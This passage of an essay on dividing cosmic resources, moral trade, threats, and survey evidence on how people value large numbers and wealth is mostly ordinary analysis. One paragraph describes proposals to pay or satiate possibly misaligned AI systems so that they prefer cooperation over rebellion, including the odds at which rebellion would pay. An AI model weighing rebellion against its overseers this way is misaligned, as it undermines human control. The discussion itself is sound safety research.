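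*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses logarithmic utility to argue that the prospect of enormous growth makes sharing more attractive. Suppose two parties each own half of everything, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold. An even split would raise the natural logarithm of each party's holdings by 6.9, and a 90% share would raise it by 7.5. If a party that tried to grab 90% and failed would keep only what it has now, the attempt would need a better than 92% chance of success to be worthwhile, compared with about 56% under linear utility.

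### Two linear groups

If both groups value resources linearly and want different things, a division that gives one group a value of s gives the other 1 − s. Each group expects 0.5 from fighting, so no division can give both more than that. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, illustrates this with one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. The paperclip agent is indifferent between two thirds of all resources for certain and a two-thirds chance of everything.

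Such groups still have a reason to avoid a destructive war. If fighting would waste a tenth of the stars, each group would expect 0.45 from it, compared with 0.5 from an even split. This reason may not be enough for a group that values resources more than proportionally. If value grows with the square of resources, an even split is worth 0.25 to the group and fighting is worth about 0.4, so it would rather fight.

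Most real disagreements are less complete than the one over paperclips and staples. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. If each side has an even chance of winning, its expected score is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A compromise could remove mainly the insects, which the ecologists care about least, and keep the large, majestic animals. Tomasik suggests that each side might then get about 60.

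On a graph of one side's value against the other's, the expected outcomes of a fight at different odds form a straight line, and the possible compromises form a curve that bulges above it. If the welfarists get x, Tomasik's illustrative curve gives the ecologists 100 − x²/100. With even odds, the Nash bargaining solution on this curve gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the figures would be about 33 and 89.

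Linear groups can gain in the same way from *hybrid goods*, which serve two views at once. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of very blissful, very wise beings. If each group considers the hybrid 80% as good as its ideal use of the resources, each gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. With two equal groups, the gain is at most twofold. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once.

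*Convergence and Compromise* is pessimistic about hybrids between linear views, because the best use of resources on each view may be highly specific. Similar views can even have less to trade than dissimilar ones. In one example, Annie and Bob both value worship but serve different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Either could probably make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

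Groups can also trade if they want different physical things. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maximiser needs planets with iron, while a rival who wants happy simulated minds needs stars for energy. A group that discounts the future might take resources available soon and leave later ones to a more patient group. If nobody can find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a less risk-averse group can give up something safer in exchange for a claim to that galaxy.

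### Near space for ordinary wants, far space for unusual ones

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the whole cosmos according to where people's values apply. The essay's "mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at weekends, concern people and places near Earth and need limited resources. Its "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, apply equally to distant galaxies and far-off times. The plan divides space into shells around Earth. The innermost shell looks like our world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Shells further out contain longer-lived and then simulated people, and the outermost may contain nothing that we would recognise as a person.

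A small model in the essay shows how much both sides could gain by dividing space by region. Holders of mundane values assign 100 units to all nearby resources and 1 unit to all distant ones, and holders of exotic values do the reverse. If they split each region evenly, each side gets 50.5 units. If each side takes the region it prefers, each gets 100 of a possible 101, or 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Value is linear in resources within each region, so the gain doesn't depend on either side having a ceiling on value. But it does depend on at least one side caring where things happen. Two groups that were impartial about location and equally able to use both regions would gain nothing by dividing space this way.

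The author puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%, the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that people with each kind of values have comparable influence when the division takes place, 45% that they still want different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. A drawback of dividing by time, with ordinary life everywhere for a million years and exotic uses afterwards, is that people's descendants would eventually have to hand over Earth.

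A commenter objects that some people's utopias are hellish to others. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, and another may see life in an environment run entirely by AI as a kind of torture. The author replies that people with such strong views about suffering usually care far more about the distant resources.

The numbers support this reply for linear views. If the satiable group gets 73 systems and the linear group thinks each is a million times as bad as a good system is good, the linear group still loses less than 10^−14 of its best feasible value. The objection is much stronger if the offended group's view has a low ceiling on value and counts good and bad things separately, since even one bad system could then reduce the achievable value by half. The objection also applies when two groups want the same small place. The author's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem,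 where some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish temple and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

Distance also affects when groups have to bargain. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster would need about 110 million years to bring in delegates from the edge as signals and send its decisions back, and would struggle to check whether distant galaxies complied. He therefore thinks a deal is easiest to make before the first probes leave. The groups could then assign regions or agree on what every probe will build. Forethought likewise imagines that most trades would involve claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. But such an agreement lasts only if the civilisations that grow from the probes keep to it for billions of years.

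### When wealth leaves only the linear wants

The deal that gives a satiable group 73 star systems works only if its members want nothing else that more systems could provide. Many people may have mixed wants, which economists often represent with *quasilinear* utility, a sum of one part that levels off and another that is linear. In an example from Forethought's essay on moral public goods, a person who spends x dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and y dollars on things like simulations of herself, has a utility of

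√x + 0.025y.

Another dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x is 400. She therefore spends her first 400 dollars on basics and the rest on simulations. With only 400 dollars, she seems to have purely satiable wants. With 10,000 dollars she spends 4% on basics, and with a billion dollars she spends 0.00004%.

A tiny linear want has the same effect on the bargain over space, because at that scale it outweighs any bounded want. If the satiable group also valued each star system at an extra millionth of a unit, a 50% chance of winning every system would be worth about 5 × 10^15 units to it, so it would reject the offer of 73 systems.

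These linear wants need not be moral. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions people who might want ever more copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or shrines to their own image. Others might want more galactic art than their rivals have. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that competition for status would do less damage than it seems, because people show off wealth by owning expensive things, and the scarce land near Earth would cost far more than a distant galaxy. Competitors would also have a reason to agree on limits, since competing for rank uses up resources without changing the total amount of rank.

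If linear wants are common, the share of space that goes to a linear moral view depends on how many rivals it has. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences, because people who want vast amounts of resources are at present unusually likely to be altruists. If one person in 200 were altruistic in this sense, altruists might control about 5% of the resources that linear groups divide among themselves. Without good hybrids, that would cap the value of the future at about 0.05 on a linear moral view, even if all the altruists agreed on the correct one.

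An earlier agreement might help. Forethought suggests that if people with quasilinear utility bargained now, goods that soon satisfy them might give them most of what they want, whereas once they are very rich, they will have only their linear wants left to bargain over. But someone who already understands how much space could offer her linear wants has no reason to give up her claim to it for little in return today. The suggestion works best if people discount distant resources or have not yet formed linear wants. People today also don't know what they would want after long reflection, which might make them more willing to accept a fair procedure.

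Mixed wants also matter for agreements with AI systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned AI trained this way might prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion, and the paper estimates that the payment could be as low as about 10 cents a day. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar proposal for AIs that want something easy to provide, such as a high score on a task. If cooperation gives an AI 99% of what it wants and it is 90% confident that its developers will keep their promise, it would prefer rebellion only if the chance of success were better than 89%. Such a deal fails with an AI that distrusts its developers or is nearly certain to win. It may also fail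 if the AI has an ambitious goal as well as easily satisfied ones, because, as *Can the AI be satisfied* argues, an AI with both satiable and insatiable wants is insatiable overall.

### Goods that everyone values a little

People whose strongest linear wants differ may still gain a lot if they also share a weaker linear want. Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with *consensium*, the essay's term for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

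Without an agreement, each person fills her galaxy with simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, each worth a thousandth of a unit to every person, so everyone gets 1,000 units. Consensium is a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that has value for all of them no matter who provides it. The switch benefits everyone as long as the number of participants exceeds the ratio between the value of a galaxy of simulations and the value of a galaxy of consensium, which is 1,000 here.

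A thousandfold gain still leaves each person far from the best future by her own standard. She would value a million galaxies of her own simulations at a million units, so the agreement raises what she gets from a millionth of the best possible value to a thousandth. Now suppose a moral view holds that consensium is the best use of resources and the simulations are worthless. By that standard, the same agreement raises the value of the future from 0 to 1, or to 0.1 if consensium is only a tenth as good as the best use. How much such cooperation could achieve therefore depends more on what people happen to value in common than on how selfish they are.

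The quasilinear example shows how coordination and the distribution of wealth interact. The essay adds a third term to each person's utility, worth 5 × 10^−12 for every dollar anyone spends on consensium, and assumes total wealth of $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
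| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When everyone contributes, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 to her, compared with 0.025 if she spent the dollar on simulations.

But each person would do even better by keeping her own galaxy while everyone else contributed. In the case with a million galaxies, she would get 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. One remedy is an *assurance contract*, which binds those who sign it only if enough people do. Forethought modelled contracts that require 90% of the population to sign. With 1,000 people who value consensium at 1% of their own simulations, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the chance of success is only 0.001%, even though signatories would gain benefits worth $900 for every $1 they paid.

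A contract that required everyone to sign would remove the temptation to free-ride, but one person could block it by refusing. People who expected such a contract might even change their own preferences so that they no longer valued consensium and would not be asked to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax, along with a wide distribution of power.

Taxation doesn't guarantee that people will choose the most widely shared good. If a nationalist values national benefits a hundred times as much as consensium, an agreement among a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to her as one among all ten billion people. A coalition might also choose something worthless, such as vast empty nature reserves, or something harmful, such as excessive punishment. Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their income on moral goods whatever the price, in which case neither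 coordination nor a different distribution of wealth would change the total spent.

Acausal trade, or cooperation between civilisations that cannot communicate, might overcome free-riding even if one person ruled the world. The ruler can expect distant agents who reason as she does to make the same choice she makes. She benefits if they spend their money on consensium, but not if they spend it on themselves. This could persuade even a fairly selfish dictator to fund consensium, but only if she accepts this kind of reasoning and believes that enough other agents are sufficiently like her.

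### How threats change the bargain

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats as well as offers. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if they had never met, whereas an ordinary trade would leave them both better off.

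A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Suppose two linear groups have even odds in a fight, and one commits itself to spending 1% of its resources, if it wins, on something the other considers a hundred times as bad as the best use of those resources is good. On a scale where winning is worth 1, the threatened group now values losing at −1 instead of 0. Its expected value from fighting falls from 0.5 to 0, while the threatening group's falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. Nash's solution then gives the threatening group about three quarters of the stars instead of half. People with good moral values may be especially reluctant to make threats, so they could lose most of what they control to extortion.

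Executed threats are worse, because they create the bad things that were threatened. Forethought considers a future in which 1% of resources go to carrying out the worst threats and everything else goes perfectly. If good and bad things have equal weight, the value of the future falls only from 1 to 0.98. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, it falls to −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

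The table gives Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. In the middle column, a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| Kind of view | With some executed threats | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bad things not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bad things weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
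| Bounded, separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a value of zero at best | Likely |
| Linear, bad things not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Linear, bad things weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic about separate aggregation with a low ceiling, because neglect or cruelty in a few star systems could spoil a future even if no one makes threats. Trade could reduce such suffering if the people who mind it have something to offer, but it would have to eliminate almost all of the suffering to keep the future from being spoiled.

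Trade also requires that each view have someone to bargain for it who is free to use what they buy. If a handful of people hold all the power, there may be no one among them to represent the correct moral view. A majority could also ban uses of space that it finds pointless but a minority values highly. Forethought compares this to most rich countries criminalising psychedelic drugs, which some people value highly but most do not.

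Forethought concludes that preventing threats would be worthwhile even if it meant sacrificing a lot, but doubts that a legal system could do so reliably. Laws already forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but they allow Bob to ask Alice for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. A law against extortion in space would have to distinguish requests like Bob's from commitments to create something another group hates, and the groups that profit from such commitments would have little reason to agree to it.

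## Surveys and experiments on how people value large numbers

The judgements about utopias and gambles that might support a low ceiling on value come mostly from philosophers and their readers. Psychologists and economists have asked thousands of other people related questions, usually about birds, children in need or imaginary civilisations. Their answers often change little when the number at stake grows tenfold or more, but it is much less clear whether the answers reflect what people value.

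### Paying to save birds

In 1991 the economist William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. They asked how much each household would pay a year, through higher prices, to cover oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this pattern *scope insensitivity*.

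Even if these amounts measured value, they would not show that value has a low ceiling. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average amount by 10%. If every further hundredfold increase raised value by another 10%, value would grow without limit. It would almost triple over the 22 powers of ten between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would then have about 0.35 of the value of the best feasible future, which is too little to count as mostly-great.

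The amounts also may not measure value. A household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds may be unable to afford $8,000 to save 200,000. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of a species may see little point in saving extra birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which is much the same whatever the number of birds.

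Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames insensitivity to scope on poor survey design. For example, people may doubt that a programme would work, or treat a small good as a symbol of a larger one. He points to more than 30 other tests that used separate groups, and argues that careful surveys can generally avoid the problem. He also rechecked Kahneman's famous claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Kahneman's own graph showed a difference of about 50%.

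Exxon paid for the bird study while preparing for lawsuits over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the damages could depend on whether courts trusted such surveys. Whitehead (2024) continues the argument in a reply to Desvousges and two co-authors about whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a programme add up to what they would pay for the whole. Carson's point about economic theory matters more for the shape of value. The theory implies that people should pay more for more of a good thing, but it does not specify how much more.

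### Whether comparison restores sensitivity

Donors can even offer less when more people need help. *Compassion Fade* (2014) reports an experiment in which the average contribution fell from 31.8 for one child to 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the children belonged to one family, it stayed at about 32 for both two and eight. Hardly anyone believes that helping eight strangers does less good than helping one, so these amounts probably reflect how strongly the donors felt. *Frozen by stress* describes a similar result by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, whose participants would give about as much for one panda as for four if the appeal was emotional.

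People usually prefer to help more victims when they see a small group and a large one side by side. In a related method, *unit asking*, donors first say what they would give for one child and then for the whole group. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, tested it on 2,000 Americans with an imaginary appeal for Christmas presents for either 20 or 200 poor children. Some participants in the unit-asking groups first said what they would give for one child, and others first said what they would give for five.

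The table's last column shows what common-sense utopia would be worth if each tenfold increase, up to 10^22 star systems, multiplied value by the same factor as in the experiment.

| | Smaller number | Larger number | Implied value of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (2,000 or 200,000) | $80 | $88 | 0.35 |
| Children (20 or 200), asked once | $39 | $75 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| Children (20 or 200), unit asking | $63 | $204 | 6 × 10^−12 |

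The last column is unreliable because the experiments cover only one or two powers of ten and the answers varied enormously. The difference between $39 and $75 was not statistically significant. Even so, under a rule where ten times as many children are worth only about three times as much, common-sense utopia would be almost worthless.

Unit asking may not reveal people's real values either. Someone who has just named an amount for one child may feel obliged to name a consistent amount for 200, even if the first amount was arbitrary.

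### Larger happy and unhappy populations

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked people which populations are better, whereas donation studies measure what people would give up. The nine online experiments in the paper had 5,776 participants in total, all in the United States.

In the experiment most relevant to a ceiling on value, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that differed only in size. Each civilisation would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Some participants judged civilisations in which everyone was happy, and others judged ones in which everyone was unhappy. All of them then judged civilisations in which everyone's life was exactly neutral. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the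 larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

As the numbers grew, participants' preference for more happy people weakened and then reversed, while their preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened. Caviola and colleagues call this "asymmetric scope sensitivity".

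People seem to simply dislike huge populations, which is another possible explanation for much of the trend. The neutral row falls by 1.17 from left to right, almost as much as the happy row, which falls by 1.41. The happy ratings are above the neutral ones by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23, and the unhappy ratings are below them by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16. Subtracting ratings in this way is crude, but it suggests that both happiness and unhappiness made less difference at larger sizes. Several participants also wrote that they were worried about crowding, despite the instructions.

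A ceiling on value cannot explain why people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, because on a bounded view more happy people always make the world at least slightly better. The answers also do not fit a ceiling set so that common-sense utopia is mostly-great. That utopia has a hundred billion people at any time, ten times as many as the largest civilisation in the experiment. On the bounded curve where one utopia is worth half the maximum, a civilisation of ten billion is worth 9.7 times as much as an equally long-lived one of one billion. If the ratings reflected a ceiling, today's population would already be close to it, and the long-run future could add little value.

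Another experiment, with 461 people, came closer to testing whether numbers can always make up for lower quality. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100, the best possible, with larger, less happy populations. A rating above 4 meant that a participant favoured the larger population.

| Larger population | Told to answer quickly | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
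| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Multiplying the last population by 10,000 hardly changed the answers. They seem to fit a variable-value view, on which extra people at a given level of happiness add only a limited amount of value. But on that view, preferring 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion at level 50 implies that 1,000 people have more than half the value of a billion equally happy people. This limit is again far too low for anyone who hopes for much from the future.

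Caviola and colleagues also asked 369 people about adding one person to either an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral lives. Participants rated adding someone extremely happy at 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the full one (4 again means no difference). Ten billion neutral lives contain no net happiness, so on bounded total utilitarianism the new person adds the same value in both worlds. The result therefore doesn't show that additional happiness counts for less when a lot exists already. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about average happiness, which one person changes greatly in an empty world but barely changes in a full one.

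David Reinstein summarised two expert reviews of the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. He considers the paper a strong start that needs follow-up.

### How bad extinction seems

Questions about extinction involve the whole future, at least implicitly. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit in which people rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Choosing the last two means judging extinction to be *uniquely bad*, because it destroys the future as well as the people alive now.

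The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
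| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Responses to the zebra and sterility versions suggest that people usually focus on the victims, although the sterility version had no significant effect in the American sample. Responses to the reminder suggest that many people had not thought about the future. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

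These results show that most people care about a very good future once they have it in mind, but not how they think its value grows with its size. Suppose the wonderful future is a common-sense utopia with 10^18 inhabitants over its lifetime. On the bounded curve, the deaths of six billion people reduce its value by about 0.000000002, and extinction reduces it by 0.5. Extinction is therefore a far greater loss than the six billion deaths on the bounded curve, as it is on the linear one. To distinguish the two curves, the researchers would have to vary the future's length or size while keeping its quality the same.

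In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 30% and 40%, respectively. These thresholds seem too high even for someone who cares only about people alive today. A 1% risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a year.

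In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first set a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so anyone who weighed deaths in proportion to their number would set a threshold of 0.0125% or less for extinction, even if their threshold for the city was 100%. The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how people ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also had no detectable effect on this ranking.

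Seeing issues side by side can also make extinction seem less important. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, just below law and order.

### Value, error or failure of imagination

Some of the insensitivity is clearly a mistake. Caviola and colleagues asked 825 people to compare populations, such as 4,000 people at happiness 60 and 6,000 at 40. Only 47% recognised that total happiness was equal in these two. In another experiment, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 extra people in misery, as long as the extra people were slightly less miserable than the original 1,000. But when asked about the principle in general terms, they said that adding such people was bad.

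But correcting the errors does not make people value populations in proportion to their total happiness. Those who calculated both totals correctly still preferred the smaller, happier population. Telling people to reflect made them give more weight to totals, but on average they still favoured 1,000 people at happiness level 100 over a billion at level 50. These preferences might reflect a real concern for quality, or the fact that nobody can picture a billion lives. If someone is indifferent between one billion and ten billion because they cannot feel the difference, their indifference is not a considered judgment that the larger number is no better.

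Comparisons between sure outcomes could not show whether people value total wellbeing linearly or with a ceiling, even if people could imagine large numbers perfectly. The two views differ only over gambles, and a rating from 1 to 7 does not measure how much better one population is than another. Researchers could learn more by offering a choice between a civilisation of ten billion people for certain and a chance of a larger one, where losing the gamble means no civilisation but kills nobody. They could keep increasing the prize and ask for the lowest chance worth accepting. If value has no ceiling, that chance falls towards zero as the prize grows. On a logarithmic view, it is about a half for a prize of 10^20 people and a quarter for 10^40. If value has a ceiling, the chance levels off above zero, and that level shows how close ten billion people are to the ceiling.

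In practice, the answers would also depend on how people react to small probabilities, and most people have no sense of how large 10^40 is. The experiments described above ask about populations of up to about ten billion, which is smaller than a single common-sense utopia, so they provide almost no direct evidence about how people value the next 22 powers of ten.

### Whether people treat good and bad alike

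The evidence on whether people give suffering more weight than happiness is mixed. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world, happiness and unhappiness mattered equally to participants, and both mattered less in a full world. But people gave suffering more weight when they judged a whole population. They were asked what percentage of a world's 1,000 people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 75% when the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the others felt as if they were being tortured. When the happiness and suffering were mild and explicitly of equal intensity, the average was about 62% and the most common answer was 51%.

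Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which 46% of people thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than one of ten billion, while 69% thought a larger population with bad lives was worse. Some comments mentioned overpopulation, and concern about it would reduce the first figure and raise the second.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that such results support the Center's own priority of preventing the worst futures. It also cites a finding that people would want about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before pressing a button to create a new world. But people may refuse to press the button because they don't want to cause suffering, even if they think the happiness of others outweighs it. In preliminary studies, Caviola and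 colleagues found that people required more happiness when asked about creating a population than when asked about its value.

Giving suffering more weight does not imply that its badness never levels off. Someone who counts each unhappy person three times could hold a linear view, a bounded one, or one with a limit on the good but not on the bad. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the question about the required share of happy people for worlds of a million, a billion and a trillion people. That share should rise towards 100% as the world grows if the good levels off and the bad does not, but stay the same if people add up good and bad with a fixed weight on suffering.

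## Data on whether people's own wants level off

Agreements to divide space could give most people nearly everything they want, as long as they want only a limited amount for themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied how much money, health and intelligence people want, and how long they want to live. Their results are evidence about how easily people could be satisfied, but only indirect evidence about how good a future of satisfied people would be.

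### Ideal wealth and ideal lives

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose between imaginary lotteries with equal odds of winning, so that they wouldn't worry about the work or risk of getting rich. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

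In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%, and was below 25% overall, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a later post about the study. Education and socioeconomic status made little difference, but younger people were more likely to want the most.

Wants that level off cannot explain these choices on their own. On a bounded curve, more money always adds something, so someone with bounded wants should still take the largest prize when the odds are the same. People who chose $10 million must have thought that more would be useless or harmful, or they answered a slightly different question about how much they would need. Many probably thought only of their own lives. At $2,000 a life, the figure in Wilkinson's malaria example, the $99.99 billion they turned down would save about 50 million people,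 and few who chose $10 million can have thought that worthless.

Bain (2022) reports in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that people who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. This fits Forethought's guess that people with roughly linear wants are unusually likely to be altruists. But when participants ranked their values, those who chose the top prize showed no more concern for helping others than anyone else did, and they cared more about power and success.

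Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions about other goods, then repeated the survey in 27 countries. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and the averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, over a third wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted maximum happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill for eternal youth, and even with the pill only 29% wanted to live forever.

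The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who chose 80 may have wanted a life with some grief in it. People also tend to avoid the ends of scales, which may be why so many wanted less than complete health. Hornsey and colleagues reply that people also gave moderate answers about IQ and lifespan, where they wrote in their own numbers. I find those answers more informative, but a person who says at 40 that she wants to live to 120 might change her mind at 119 if she were still young and healthy.

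The answers also varied by culture. In places where traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism predominate, the median lifespan people wanted if they could stay young forever was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. If ideals vary this much between cultures, they could also change a lot over the long run.

### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000.

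The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found a plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people. In that group, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it, perhaps because money does little to ease bereavement or depression. Among people in the middle, happiness kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

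Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the original plateau partly to the survey questions. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot. People with high incomes already had 89% of the highest possible score for positive feelings, so the questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Any scale with a maximum can have this problem. Even if happiness had no upper limit, people's ratings of it on a 100-point scale would have to level off at or below 100.

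If happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, it is strongly concave in income but has no ceiling. As Killingsworth explains in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?*, a 10% rise in income goes with the same gain in happiness at any level of income. In the joint study, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling. Those 1.2 points take another $15,000 for someone on $15,000 and another $250,000 for someone on $250,000. If the line continued, gaining 25 points beyond the level at $250,000 would take an income of about $320 billion a year.

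Wants of this shape could still be easy to satisfy if space were divided up, since about 2% of the stars is enough for a near-best future on the logarithmic curve.

### Happiness among the very rich

Few surveys include enough rich people to show whether happiness keeps rising with income at the top. *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985) compared 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans with 62 people from the same areas. The rich group was only modestly happier, and nobody in it considered money a major source of happiness.

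*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed two surveys that together covered more than 4,000 millionaires from 17 countries. In the first, average life satisfaction differed by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale between groups whose wealth ranged from $1.5 million to over $15 million. In the second, only people with more than $10 million were detectably happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million.

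A newer study by Killingsworth suggests a much larger difference between the rich and everyone else. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, he compared 33,000 working Americans with two groups of wealthy people from earlier research. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy. The gap between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy were also significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000.

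A logarithmic curve can produce gaps of this size. If a low income is $20,000 and a middle one $75,000, the curve predicts that the gap between $75,000 and about $4 million will be three times the gap between $20,000 and $75,000. However, the comparison combines different surveys and does not show that money causes happiness, since happier people may earn more. The small differences among Donnelly's millionaires suggest a flatter curve at the top, but over a third of those in the first survey had personal incomes below $50,000, so their wealth is a poor guide to their income.

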